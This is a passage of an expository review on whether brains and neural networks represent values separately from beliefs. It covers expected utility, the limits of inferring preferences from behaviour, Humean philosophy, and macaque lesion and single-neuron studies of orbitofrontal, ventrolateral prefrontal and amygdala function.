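# Whether brains and neural networks represent values separately from beliefs about the world

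## What it means for values and beliefs to be separate

Decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, treats a choice as depending on two separate things, what the agent believes is likely to happen and how good each outcome would be for it. Whether brains and artificial neural networks also keep these separate is an empirical question. If they do, an experimenter might be able to read, change or remove one without disturbing the other.

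Take a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*. Rain has a probability of 0.6. Staying dry but having to lug an umbrella around is worth 5 to the walker, getting wet is worth 0, and being dry with free hands is worth 10. These numbers are utilities. The expected utility of an act $A$ weights the utility of each possible outcome $o$ by the probability of that outcome if the walker does $A$:

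$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

Taking the umbrella has a value of 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it has an expected value of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker takes it.

Either of two changes would reverse the decision. If the forecast improves and the probability of rain drops to 0.4, leaving the umbrella is worth 6 and taking it is worth 5. If the forecast stays the same but the walker comes to care less about getting wet, so that the utilities are 4, 2 and 8 instead of 5, 0 and 10, leaving the umbrella is worth 4.4 and taking it is worth 4. The order of the three outcomes stays the same, so the sizes of the utilities matter as well as their ranking. In both cases, an onlooker sees a person without an umbrella.

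A belief is whatever a system takes to be true or likely, including the probability it gives to an outcome. Its world model is all of its beliefs together, both about how things are and about what leads to what. Utility is how good an outcome is for the agent, regardless of how likely it is. People often want to use or change one without the other. A patient would like a treatment decision to rest on the doctor's probabilities and her own utilities. Someone correcting an AI system's goals would like to do so without changing its knowledge of chemistry.

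### "Value" in reinforcement learning

Much of the research on this question borrows its vocabulary from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. There the word "value" has a technical meaning that already combines the two parts. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, distinguish the reward that an agent gets in a state from the value of that state, which is the total reward the agent can expect to collect from there on. In symbols, for an agent with a fixed way of behaving:

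$$V(s) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s)\,\big[\,r(s') + \gamma V(s')\,\big]$$

Here $P(s' \mid s)$ is the chance that state $s'$ follows state $s$, $r(s')$ is the reward in $s'$, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. The sum includes both probabilities and rewards, so different combinations of the two can give the same value. A state with a value of 3 may lead for certain to a reward of 3, or it may offer a 30% chance of a reward of 10. If the value of a state that leads to juice falls by half, the agent may have learned that juice comes less often, or it may like juice less. "Expected value" is a clearer name for this quantity. Neurons reported to "encode value" may encode utility, probability or the product of the two, and telling these apart requires varying the size of the reward and its probability independently.

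Some learning systems keep beliefs about the world separate from utilities by design. A model-based agent stores a model of what leads to what, along with the rewards, and calculates expected values when it needs them. A model-free agent may store only the expected values, in which case it has no separate representation of utility. If an outcome becomes less appealing, the model-based agent can adjust at once, but the model-free agent has to experience the outcome again before its stored values change.

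### Three grades of separation

Beliefs and utilities are separately readable if an experimenter can decode each from the system's activity while the other varies. In brains, researchers test this by recording from neurons while an animal or person faces outcomes whose probability and size change independently. In networks, they record the activations, which are the numbers the network's units take while it processes an input. They then fit a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations whose weights are chosen so that the sum predicts a given quantity.

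A successful probe shows that a network's activity contains certain information but not that the network uses it, and a pattern of activity only counts as a representation if the system uses it. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) patterns its definition of "world model" on probing and describes its criteria as relatively weak. It leaves for later work networks that jointly model states, actions and the results of actions, which is the case that matters most for an agent.

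Values and beliefs are separate in a stronger sense if they are separately changeable, meaning that one can change while the other stays the same. Researchers usually test this in animals through revaluation, which changes how good an outcome is after the animal has learned how to reach it, for instance by letting it eat its fill of one food. The nearest equivalent in networks is steering, in which researchers add a chosen direction (a list of numbers, one per unit) to the activations while the network runs and watch how its behaviour changes.

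In *Separate Modifiability and the Search for Processing Modules*, Saul Sternberg (2003) calls two processes distinct if one manipulation changes process A but not B, and another changes B but not A. He stresses that showing a process did not change takes positive evidence, since a small study can easily miss a real effect. In one brain-recording experiment he reviews, making letters harder to tell from digits changed the time people took to select a hand by an average of only 2.5 milliseconds. But with just six participants, the 95% confidence interval reached about 15 milliseconds. Anyone claiming that steering changed a model's preferences but not its beliefs needs a similar bound on how much the beliefs might have changed.

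In the last grade, the two quantities are separately removable, so damage can abolish one and spare the other. Neuroscientists look for a double dissociation, in which damage to area A impairs only task 1 and damage to area B impairs only task 2. Lesion studies have separated an outcome's desirability from its likelihood in this way. Sternberg worries that such results compare tasks. Inferring the underlying processes from them requires assuming a theory of how the brain does each task, which the comparison doesn't test.

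The counterpart in networks is ablation, which removes a unit or a direction to see what the network loses. Ablations can mislead too. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a network that predicts which of 24 places an agent is heading for, based on the agent's movements. The network has one part for the agent's beliefs and another for its desires. Removing the desire part makes the predictions much worse, while removing the belief part hardly changes them. Yet in counterfactual tests the belief part did causally affect the intact network's predictions, and the network without it could not answer questions about what an agent would do if it believed a given place was closed. Removing the belief part had little effect on the ordinary predictions because the agents believed that at most five of the 24 places were closed in any episode, so their beliefs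 seldom made a difference to the prediction.

Even a tiny system can meet some of these grades without meeting the others. If one unit carries $p + u$ and another carries $p - u$, where $p$ is a probability and $u$ a utility, then half their sum gives $p$ and half their difference gives $u$, so both are readable. Adding 0.1 to each unit raises the probability by 0.1 and leaves the utility unchanged, so the probability is also separately changeable. But deleting either unit loses both quantities. Subtracting the average of the two units from each would remove only $p$, but this operates on a direction, which is easy in software and impossible with a lesion, so "separately removable" is a harder test for brains than for networks.

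### Why behaviour alone cannot settle it

A choice is what Sternberg calls a composite measure, because an agent's beliefs and utilities both contribute to it. Inferring either one from choices would be simpler than using recordings, but it requires knowing how the two combine. In expected utility they are multiplied, so an error in one can cancel an error in the other.

Suppose Ann gives rain a probability of 0.5, and write $u_R$ and $u_S$ for the utility to her of an act's result in rain and in sunshine. Ben thinks rain has a probability of only 0.25. Everything that happens in the rain matters twice as much to him as to her, though, and everything that happens in sunshine two-thirds as much. For any act at all, Ben's expected utility is

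$$0.25 \times 2u_R + 0.75 \times \tfrac{2}{3}u_S = 0.5\,u_R + 0.5\,u_S,$$

which is Ann's. With the umbrella, and a raincoat as a third option, the numbers look like this:

| Act | Ann: utility in rain, in sun | Ann: expected utility | Ben: utility in rain, in sun | Ben: expected utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Take umbrella | 5, 5 | 5 | 10, 3⅓ | 5 |
| Leave umbrella | 0, 10 | 5 | 0, 6⅔ | 5 |
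| Wear raincoat | 4, 8 | 6 | 8, 5⅓ | 6 |

Both wear the raincoat, and both are indifferent between the other two acts. No further choice would distinguish them, because the same adjustment works for any pair of probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. Replacing a probability of rain $p$ with $q$ leaves every expected utility unchanged if the utilities in rain are multiplied by $p/q$ and the utilities in sunshine by $(1-p)/(1-q)$.

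This is the problem of state-dependent utility, which Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane set out in *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990). Leonard Savage's method for deriving probabilities from preferences gets a unique answer by assuming that an outcome is worth the same in every state of the world. That assumption is false for Ben, because carrying an umbrella and staying dry is worth 10 to him in the rain and 3⅓ in the sun. But he makes the same choices as Ann, so his choices satisfy Savage's axioms as well as hers do, and the method would wrongly assign him a probability of 0.5. Offering him bets on the weather wouldn't help, because a pound is also worth more to him in the rain than in the sun. The same worry applies to attempts to infer a language model's degrees of belief from its bets and other choices, such as *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), because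 they have to assume some form for the model's preferences.

State dependence also occurs in less contrived cases than Ben's, since money can be worth more or less to someone who is ill. The trade-off between beliefs and utilities causes trouble even in a statistical model that doesn't allow perfect cancellation. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), a methodological study with an application to language models, found that at realistic sample sizes, choices under uncertainty barely narrow down the combination of beliefs and utilities behind them. The paper presents this as an observed feature of its estimates, not as an impossibility theorem. In theory, choices can sometimes determine both quantities. The cancellation depends on expected utility being linear in the probabilities, and economists have shown that some rules without this linearity, such as planning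 for the worst of several candidate probabilities, allow choices to fix both under certain conditions. In Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, by contrast, the permitted rescalings change probability and utility together, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.

Ann and Ben are rational. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped that assumption and found that the problem gets worse. They imagined an observer who knows how the environment works and knows a person's policy, meaning what the person would do in every situation. The observer wants to split the policy into a reward function and a "planner", which turns a reward function into behavior and contains all of the person's rationality and bias. Any reward function will fit, because one can always posit a planner that produces the observed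 policy whatever reward function it receives.

A person who walks out into the rain without an umbrella might like being wet and plan well. She might also hate being wet and always pick the worst plan, or want nothing and simply act this way. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that three degenerate ways to split behavior into a reward and a planner, roughly like these, are compatible with every policy. In the first, each action the person takes has a reward of 1, and she greedily picks the action with the highest reward. In the second, all the signs are reversed, and she picks the action with the lowest reward. In the third, the reward is zero everywhere, and the planner is just the policy.

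People usually rule out silly hypotheses by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward function, and found that preferring simplicity doesn't help. Any split must contain enough information to generate the policy, and the degenerate splits contain little else, so they are about as short as a split can be. A split that people would call reasonable needs more information, such as how strongly an irrelevant number sways what someone will pay, and why it sways them more for chocolate than for wine. Simplicity also can't determine the sign of the reward function, because reversing both the planner and the reward function adds only two minus signs and leaves the policy unchanged.

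Some of these claims are more secure than others. Program length depends on the programming language, and the claim that the reasonable split is more complex is a conjecture, which the paper supports with informal arguments. The sign reversal needs only a language that can express it briefly. It is also the most damaging claim, because a helper that accepted the reversed reward function as correct would work against the person. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they go wrong, and that these can't come from observation. People evidently share many such assumptions, or they would not agree as often as they do about each other's motives.

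In current work on language models, researchers choose these assumptions themselves. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates a model's preferences and its decision flaws together, from its moves in a repeated game. The likelihood of each candidate combination of preferences and flaws is calculated by multiplying the probabilities it assigns to the moves the model made. The method can favour some candidates over others because the researchers fixed in advance the form of the utility function, the planning procedure and the behaviour of the other player.

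Behaviour can also reveal a good deal about beliefs once the goals are known. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that one can extract an approximate world model from the policy of any agent that is competent at a wide enough range of goals, and that the approximation improves as the agent gets better or its goals get more complex. The proof covers agents trained without an explicit model. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from a policy and a world model, and this result derives a world model from a policy and a goal. Each method needs two of the three, so an observer who has only the policy cannot use any of them.

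The remaining option is to look inside the head. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, a draft by the philosopher Edward Elliott, argues that two descriptions of an agent can determine the same preferences without being psychologically equivalent. If so, there is a fact about whether someone is an Ann or a Ben, and a signal in the head that tracked the chance of rain could show which. Recordings can provide a kind of evidence that behavior can't, though interpreting them still requires assumptions about which activity counts as belief and which as utility.

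### Hume's division and its critics

The idea that values and beliefs are distinct goes back at least to David Hume. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he argued that people use reason to learn what causes what, but that reason alone never moves anyone to act. Learning that one thing leads to another makes no difference to people who care about neither. Hume wrote that "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions", and he held that a passion cannot be true or false because it represents nothing.

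Hume allowed that beliefs affect desires. A person may long for a fruit because she thinks it is delicious, and stop longing for it when someone convinces her that it isn't. On a Humean reading, the fruit lost its expected value, but her liking for delicious things did not change. Hume also warned that introspection is a poor guide, because calm desires feel so much like reasoning that people mistake them for it.

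Neil Sinhababu, a modern defender of the view, divides it into two theses: action requires a desire and no mental states beyond a desire and a belief about means, and reasoning can change a desire only if another desire is among its premises. Philosophers often describe the difference between beliefs and desires as one of "direction of fit". PhilPapers' *Desire and Motivation* explains that a belief's function is to match the world, while a desire's is to get the world to match it. Some philosophers think that a single state, a "besire", can do both. Michael Smith objected that nothing can have both directions of fit at once. According to lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, however, the two directions can apply to different contents: the belief that racism is wrong aims to be true, and the desire that comes with it is for less racism. Smith's remaining objection, according to the notes,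 is that besires explain nothing that ordinary beliefs and desires don't.

David Lewis's *Desire as Belief* (1988) argues against the simplest way of merging values and beliefs, on which an agent desires something exactly as much as she believes it to be good. Let $G$ be the proposition that $A$ is good, so that the desire for $A$ equals $P(G)$. Lewis assumed that learning that $A$ is true shouldn't by itself change how much one desires $A$. It follows that $P(G \mid A) = P(G)$, and this has to hold whatever else the agent has learned. But suppose she learns only that at least one of $A$ and $G$ is true. Outside trivial cases, this raises $P(G)$ but leaves $P(G \mid A)$ unchanged, because $A$ already guaranteed what she has just learned, so the equation fails. *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory* (1997) argues that the anti-Humean can escape by adopting causal decision theory, which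 evaluates acts by what they bring about, or by holding that the proof applies only to hyper-idealised agents. The second reply would exempt brains and language models, which are not idealised in that way.

In a newer challenge, Aronowitz (2025) accepts that desires and beliefs are different states but denies that all of a person's values are in their desires. *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* describes Masha, who grew up in an observant Jewish home and later became a committed atheist. When Masha plans lunch, she still asks herself whether to have meat or dairy. Her explicit preferences are secular, but the categories she uses to think about food still carry her old values and affect what she eats. Hamza cares about birds and knows that coated windows are safer for them, but he shops for windows by the number of panes. He buys the wrong window even though nothing is wrong with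 his utilities or beliefs. Aronowitz concludes that how a person divides up possibilities is part of what that person values.

A Humean can answer that Masha's habit of thought merely lags behind her desires and that she ought to update it. Aronowitz replies that human categories come from too many other sources to merely reflect present desires. In one experiment, people watched videos and pressed a key whenever they thought a new event had begun. French speakers tended to press when the direction of movement changed and German speakers did not, which fits how the two languages use verbs of motion. This is decent evidence that categories have sources besides current desires, but much weaker evidence that they store values. Aronowitz knows of no experiment on cases like Masha's.

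If Aronowitz is right, an experimenter could find and cleanly edit an agent's reward signal and still miss some of what the agent values. The argument doesn't apply to certain artificial agents, such as a maze-solver whose designer fixes the reward and then picks the categories that serve it best. A language model that learned its categories from human writing before any reward training looks more like Masha.

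## Lesions that separate how much an outcome is wanted from how likely it is

In 2017 Peter Rudebeck, Richard Saunders, Dawn Lundgren and Elisabeth Murray directly tested whether brain damage can disrupt responses to how much a reward is wanted separately from responses to how likely it is. They reported that macaques with damage to one part of the frontal lobe could no longer keep track of how likely a reward was, though they still responded to how much they wanted it. Damage to the neighbouring part had the reverse effect.

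The two parts are the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) and the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex (vlPFC). The OFC is the underside of the frontal lobe, just above the eye sockets. The vlPFC lies beside it, on the lower part of the lobe's outer surface, and in macaques a groove called the lateral orbital sulcus marks the border. Anatomists number the areas of the OFC 11, 13 and 14, and those of the vlPFC 12 (also written 47/12) and 45. The connections of the two regions give little reason to expect a sharp split between them. In *Prefrontal cortex interactions with the amygdala in primates*, Murray and Fellows (2021) point out that both receive information about objects' appearance from visual areas in the temporal lobe, and both connect with the amygdala, a cluster of nuclei deep in that lobe.

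### One task for probability and one for desirability

The 2017 experiment compared monkeys with OFC lesions, monkeys with vlPFC lesions and unoperated controls. Neuroscience News' *Two Distinct Brain Regions Have Independent Influence on Decision-Making* (2017) describes the two tasks that all three groups did. In one, the monkeys chose between pictures on a touch screen. Each picture had some chance of producing a banana-flavoured pellet, and the researchers changed these chances from time to time. The pellet was always the same, so the monkeys only had to keep track of the probabilities.

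In the other task, the monkeys chose between objects that hid peanuts and objects that hid M&Ms. For the revaluation (here a devaluation), the researchers let each monkey eat its fill of one food just before the test. *Prefrontal mechanisms of behavioral flexibility, emotion regulation and value updating* (Rudebeck, Saunders and colleagues, 2013) describes the method as the same laboratory had used it before. The monkeys first learned 60 pairs of objects, with food under one object in each pair. Thirty of the rewarded objects always hid one food and thirty always hid the other. On a test day, a monkey got a box of one food and ate until it had taken nothing for five minutes. It then made 30 choices, each between an object for the food it was full of and an object for the other food. Every object still hid its usual food, so the only change was in how much the monkey wanted one of the foods.

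The test score adds up, across two foods, how many fewer of a food's objects a monkey picks after eating its fill of that food. *Ventrolateral prefrontal cortex is required for performance of a strategy implementation task* (Baxter, Gaffan and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of a monkey that normally picks 18 peanut objects and 12 M&M objects. If it picks only 5 peanut objects when full of peanuts, and 7 M&M objects when full of M&Ms, it scores (18 − 5) + (12 − 7) = 18. A monkey that chose the same way whether or not it was full would score about zero, and one that never picked an object for the food it was full of would score 30. Control monkeys averaged 21.83 in *Dorsolateral prefrontal lesions do not impair tests of scene learning and decision-making* (2008).

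The results in 2017 were:

| Group | Keeps up with changing probabilities | Shifts away from the food it is full of |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unoperated controls | Yes | Yes |
| OFC lesions | Yes | No |
| vlPFC lesions | No | Yes |

Monkeys with OFC lesions failed the satiation task but passed the slot machine task, and monkeys with vlPFC lesions did the reverse. This double dissociation is much stronger evidence than the OFC result alone, which could mean only that the satiation task is more sensitive to frontal lobe damage in general. If that were the explanation, the monkeys with vlPFC lesions, which failed the slot machine task, should have failed the satiation task too.

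This is still a comparison of tasks, which is what worried Sternberg about lesion studies. Monkeys had to learn from each new result in the slot machine task, while in the satiation task they relied on associations they already had. The slot machine task also used one kind of reward, while the satiation task used two. Either difference might be relevant to one region and not the other.

Neuroscience News reports that monkeys with OFC lesions preferred the M&M objects after filling up on M&Ms. This is odd, because a monkey that merely failed to take its satiety into account should have chosen the two foods about as often as usual, which for most monkeys meant about equally. The 2013 experiment found only that monkeys with OFC lesions shifted their choices less than controls did, which is enough to support the argument.

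### Why fibre-sparing lesions matter

The 2017 lesions spared nerve fibres, which turns out to be crucial. Researchers had traditionally removed the OFC by suction (aspiration), which also cuts fibres that pass through or near the region on their way elsewhere. The alternative is to inject an excitotoxin, a chemical that kills neurons by overstimulating them but leaves passing fibres intact.

After suction lesions of the OFC, monkeys did badly at reversal learning. In this task, one of two objects hides food, and once the monkey has learned which, the experimenter moves the food to the other object. The food is just as good as before, so the task tests whether the monkey can update its belief about which object leads to food. Monkeys with suction lesions also failed the satiation task. Taken at face value, these results imply that the OFC was needed for changing both beliefs and utilities.

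Rudebeck and colleagues repeated these tests with excitotoxic lesions in seven monkeys. They made an average of 92 injections in each hemisphere, about 2 mm apart, and estimated that these destroyed 77% of the OFC on average (64% to 96% in individual animals). Over nine reversals, the seven monkeys switched to the newly rewarded object as quickly as the controls, while three monkeys from an earlier suction study had made far more errors. Suction lesions also make monkeys less afraid of snakes, but the excitotoxic lesions did not. Both kinds of lesion impaired the monkeys similarly on the satiation task, so the injections had damaged something that this task depends on but reversal learning doesn't.

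To test whether cut fibres had caused the earlier deficits, the researchers used suction to remove a strip of cortex only 3 mm wide at the back of the OFC in three monkeys. Both deficits reappeared. The monkeys made many more errors in reversal learning, even though they had done the task before, and they readily reached past a moving toy snake to get food. Many fibres between the temporal and frontal lobes pass close to this strip. The group was small, but it is hard to see why losing a sliver of the OFC would impair reversal learning more than losing most of it, unless cutting the fibres was responsible.

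The result may not hold for all mammals. OFC lesions do impair reversal learning in rats and marmosets, although the deficits are often temporary and limited to the first few reversals. Rudebeck and colleagues suggest that species may solve the task in different ways, or that the OFC took on different functions as their brains evolved, but they had no settled explanation for the marmoset results.

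Baxter and colleagues had found a similar double dissociation in macaques by 2009, using suction lesions and a different task from the slot machine. Their monkeys saw pairs of pictures, one from a "persistent" category and one from a "sporadic" one. Choosing persistent pictures four times in a row earned a pellet. After that, a single sporadic choice earned another, but further sporadic choices earned nothing until the monkey had completed another run of four. A monkey that chose perfectly would need 2.5 trials per pellet, and one that chose at random would need about 16. All the rewards were the same, so doing well depended on knowing which sequence of choices earned pellets and sticking to it.

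Monkeys with vlPFC lesions got worse at this task after surgery. They broke off runs of persistent choices too early and missed sporadic choices that would have been rewarded, which looks more like disorganised behaviour than impulsiveness. Monkeys with OFC lesions were unimpaired on this task but impaired on the satiation task, where monkeys with vlPFC lesions performed normally.

The comparison on the satiation task included only three monkeys with vlPFC lesions, three with OFC lesions and four controls, partly because one monkey liked M&Ms so much that he would not choose peanut objects. The vlPFC group's scores did not differ significantly from the controls' (p = 0.59), but with so few animals this is weak evidence that the lesion had no effect. Every monkey in the vlPFC group scored better than every monkey in the OFC group, which is more telling, although with three in each group even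 a complete separation only gives p = 0.05.

Baxter and colleagues removed the vlPFC by suction, which can also cut other fibres. That extra damage can easily cause a deficit but is unlikely to prevent one. The monkeys' remaining abilities are therefore fairly good evidence that the region isn't needed for revaluation, but their trouble with the sequences might be partly due to damaged fibres. The task also involved no probabilities once a monkey knew the rules, so the result supports a broader role for the vlPFC in acting on knowledge of what leads to what, and provides little evidence about estimating chances in particular.

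### What the lesioned monkeys still knew

Monkeys without a vlPFC still have some beliefs about the world. They can pass the satiation task, which requires remembering which objects hide peanuts and which hide M&Ms. This doesn't fit a division in which utilities are in the OFC and beliefs are in the vlPFC. These monkeys lose the more specific ability to revise their estimates of how likely a picture is to yield a reward. Murray and Fellows connect this loss with "credit assignment", which means working out which of several recent choices produced a reward. When credit assignment fails, a reward makes the monkey more likely to repeat choices it made just before or just after the one that produced the reward.

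Monkeys with OFC lesions also keep their utilities. If they can see the two foods, they take the one they aren't full of. They fail to do this only when the food is hidden and they have to choose between the objects covering it.

There are at least two possible explanations. The monkey's stored estimate of what peanuts are worth may not have changed while it was eating them. Or the monkey may know that an object hides something good but not that it hides peanuts, so being full of peanuts gives it no reason to avoid the object. The second explanation would undermine the dissociation, because the lesion would have removed a belief. It is a serious possibility, since the OFC carries information about the sensory properties of expected foods as well as their worth.

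In *Specialized areas for value updating and goal selection in the primate orbitofrontal cortex*, Murray, Moylan and colleagues (2015) infused a drug that temporarily silences neurons into either area 13, at the back of the orbitofrontal cortex, or area 11, about 5 mm further forward. Five monkeys received the drug before eating their fill in some sessions, and afterwards, just before choosing, in others.

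Silencing area 13 before the meal impaired the monkeys' later choices, but silencing it after the meal did not. This suggests that area 13 helps update the food's value while the monkey is eating, which is a change in utility in the strict sense. If area 13 were needed to remember which picture went with which food, silencing it at the time of choice should also have impaired the monkeys' choices. Inactivating the amygdala has the same pattern of effects, and the two regions appear to update value together. Monkeys missing the amygdala on one side of the brain and the OFC on the other, so that the two cannot interact within either hemisphere, also fail the satiation task.

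The timing was reversed for area 11. Silencing it after the meal impaired the monkeys' choices, even though they had already had ample opportunity to register that they were full. Silencing it before the meal had no effect, which is puzzling because the researchers expected that dose to last through the choices as well. Murray and Fellows describe area 11 as necessary at the time of choice if it was active while the food's value was being updated. This suggests that another region can take over when area 11 is silenced throughout, but the experiment didn't identify one. It also didn't establish whether silencing area 11 stops monkeys from recalling the food's new value or from recalling which food the picture represents.

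### Knowing a value and using it

People can report how much they want something, so experiments with patients can separate having a value from acting on it. In *Selective impairment of goal-directed decision-making following lesions to the human ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, Reber, Feinstein and colleagues (2017) gave a satiation test to six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC). The vmPFC is a loosely defined region that includes the inner part of the OFC and the cortex just above it on the inner wall of the frontal lobe. The researchers compared these patients with healthy people and with patients who had temporal lobe damage.

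*Cortical areas needed for choosing actions based on desires* (Manohar and Akam, 2017) describes the experiment, in which participants learned that pressing one key made a vending machine deliver capsules of a sweet food and pressing another delivered a savoury one. They chose freely for a while, ate as much as they could of one of the foods, and then chose again, knowing that they would have to eat whatever they collected. Both comparison groups now pressed the key for the devalued food less often, but the patients with vmPFC damage pressed it as often as before.

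These patients had learned what the keys did as well as anyone else and, like the comparison groups, rated the food they had just eaten as much less desirable than before. So they had a correct belief about which key delivered the food and an up-to-date utility for the food, but they still pressed the key. Murray and Fellows describe this as a disconnection between knowledge and action, and they see the same disconnection in macaques with OFC lesions.

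Manohar and Akam raise a problem with this reading. In the standard test, the experimenter delivers no food after the devaluation, so participants have to rely on what they learned earlier. Here the machines kept delivering capsules, so healthy participants could have noticed the unwanted food arriving and learned during the test to press the other key, without predicting the consequences. The patients' failure might then reflect a general difficulty in changing their behaviour. The macaques also received food during their tests, but each object appeared only once per session, so they had no chance to learn to avoid a particular object. Baxter and colleagues found no sign that the monkeys changed their choices as a session went on.

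Human lesions are also hard to interpret because strokes and tumours damage fibres, and the 2013 experiment showed how misleading that can be. A study that Murray and Fellows review avoided this problem by applying magnetic pulses to the side of the frontal lobe in healthy volunteers, to disrupt the network that includes the OFC. The volunteers then kept choosing images that predicted the smell of a food they were full of, although they rated the smells normally. Other work suggests that immediate liking can also survive vmPFC damage. *Economic and social values in the brain* (2023) reports that patients in a gambling task rated the pleasantness of winning money normally, although they felt less disappointment than other people and no regret.

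Together with the area 11 result, this makes it likely that a brain can contain an accurate, current utility that has no influence on a given choice. Someone who inferred the patients' values from their ratings would have correctly learned what they liked but wrongly predicted their key presses, because those values didn't guide the presses.

In a separate experiment in the 2017 macaque study, monkeys with vmPFC lesions could choose based on probability alone or desirability alone, but they did worse when they had to compare values. This would make sense if the OFC and vlPFC each contribute to a comparison that happens elsewhere.

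### Recordings from the two regions

If each region dealt with only one of the two quantities, recordings from monkeys without lesions should show desirability in one region and probability in the other. In two studies that Frederic Stoll and Peter Rudebeck published in 2024, macaques chose between options that differed in the flavour of the juice and in the chance of getting it.

Neural activity broadly matches the lesion results. *Preferences reveal dissociable encoding across prefrontal-limbic circuits* (Stoll and Rudebeck, 2024) found that activity in the OFC mainly reflected flavour and activity in the vlPFC mainly reflected probability. But encoding a flavour is different from encoding how much the monkey wants it, since a picture can predict apple juice whether or not the monkey likes apple juice. The paper also found that the monkeys' preferences shaped activity in both regions, so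 the vlPFC carried information about what the monkeys wanted as well as what was likely. This conflicts with most theories, which hold that the OFC is where the brain combines an animal's preferences with everything else that bears on a choice.

Stoll and Rudebeck's other study, *Dissociable Representations of Decision Variables within Subdivisions of the Macaque Orbital and Ventrolateral Frontal Cortex* (2024), compared the numbered areas within the OFC and vlPFC. Area 12o, the part of the vlPFC next to the OFC, mainly represented probability, while area 12l, also in the vlPFC, combined several attributes of the options. Stoll and Rudebeck's *Decision-making shapes dynamic inter-areal communication within macaque ventral frontal cortex* (2024) found that 12l and 12o had the strongest functional links with other areas. They were also more likely to receive information from the rest of the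 ventral frontal cortex than to send it, as one would expect of areas that combine different kinds of information. Probability may not be a single variable here either, since *Brain activity, disruption and connectivity comparisons identify origins of human metacognition* (2026) links two vlPFC areas, 45a and 47/12o, to different kinds of probability judgement.

So the division between the two regions still holds, but only as a difference in emphasis. Mixed signals in the vlPFC are consistent with the lesion results, because a lesion shows only whether an animal needs a region for some task. Murray and Fellows report that neurons in area 12o of the vlPFC change their firing as a monkey becomes full, so the region evidently carries information about satiety, yet monkeys without a vlPFC pass the satiation task.

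A behaviour can depend on a brain region even if the region doesn't store the information the behaviour uses. Cutting the fibres behind the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) severely impaired reversal learning, but monkeys that had lost most of the OFC's own cells learned reversals normally. Similarly, a monkey that has eaten its fill of peanuts will avoid them later only if area 13 was working while it ate. Area 13 can be inactive when the monkey chooses, so the updated value must by then be available from somewhere else.

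## Neurons that signal probability, reward size or both

The amygdala works with area 13 to update what a food is worth, but many of its neurons respond to how likely a reward is as well as to how good it would be. Grabenhorst and Báez-Mendoza (2025), in *Dynamic coding and sequential integration of multiple reward attributes*, gave monkeys the two pieces of information one after the other and recorded from single neurons to find out whether the same cells carry both. Lesions can't be used to test this, because they destroy a region's cells indiscriminately.

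### Probability first, then size

On each trial the monkey saw a picture that stood for the chance of a reward (25%, 50% or 75%), and then a bar whose height stood for the reward's size. All 15 combinations of the three probabilities and five sizes occurred, so neither attribute revealed the other. The monkeys had nothing to choose between, so a neuron's activity couldn't reflect a comparison of options. In a separate task, both probability and size affected the monkeys' choices.

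Each reward probability was represented by two pictures, a coloured fractal and a monochrome sector. A neuron that tracks probability should respond to both in the same way, while one that responds to a picture's appearance should respond to only one. Of the 483 neurons in the study, 148 coded probability in at least one format and 84 did so in both. But 14 of those 84 fired more for likely rewards in one format and less in the other. That leaves 70 neurons, about 15% of the total, that coded probability the same way in both formats. The researchers had favoured neurons that visibly responded to something in the task, so the share across the whole amygdala is probably lower.

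How many of the probability neurons also responded to reward size depends on the analysis. One analysis used a fixed window after each cue, and another slid a short window across the whole trial:

| Analysis | Probability only | Size only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed windows | 19 | 52 | 69 |
| Sliding window | 50 | 129 | 74 |

Of the neurons that coded probability, 22% did not respond to reward size when analyzed with fixed windows, and 40% did not when analyzed with a sliding window. In both analyses, most neurons that coded probability also responded to reward size.

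Neuroscientists call it mixed selectivity when a neuron responds to more than one variable. Beliefs and utilities can still be read separately from a group of such neurons if the neurons mix them in different proportions, as in the earlier example of units carrying $p + u$ and $p - u$. If all the neurons mix them in the same proportions, extra activity could mean either a likelier reward or a bigger one.

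Grabenhorst and Báez-Mendoza looked for such an overlap with a decoder, a program that learns to classify patterns of activity across many neurons. They trained it to distinguish low from high probability using activity from the first cue, then tested whether it could distinguish small from large rewards using activity from the second. It did so with high accuracy, although it had not been trained on reward size. A decoder trained on size was much worse at classifying probability, though still better than chance. The transfer worked in both directions in the lateral nucleus of the amygdala, but in the basolateral nucleus a decoder trained on size did no better than chance at classifying probability.

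So the pattern of neural activity for a likely reward resembles the pattern for a large one, as if both signalled a good outcome. This is a problem for reading beliefs out of a brain or a network, because a probe that predicts probability very well at one moment may give a high probability at another just because the reward is large.

Reward size is also only a stand-in for utility. The researchers did not vary how much the monkeys wanted the reward, so a neuron that tracks size might represent only a belief about how much reward is coming, not how good it would be.

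Only 30 neurons (6%) appeared to code expected value, the product of probability and size, which is about as many as chance would produce. The researchers could calculate expected value accurately by multiplying the average responses of the probability neurons and the size neurons themselves. However, 99 neurons combined the two attributes to track risk, meaning the variance of the reward, which for a given size is greatest when the probability is 50%. In earlier work by the same researchers, where monkeys saw both attributes at once and had to choose, amygdala neurons did code an integrated value, so what these neurons compute may depend on the task.

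### Comparing like with like

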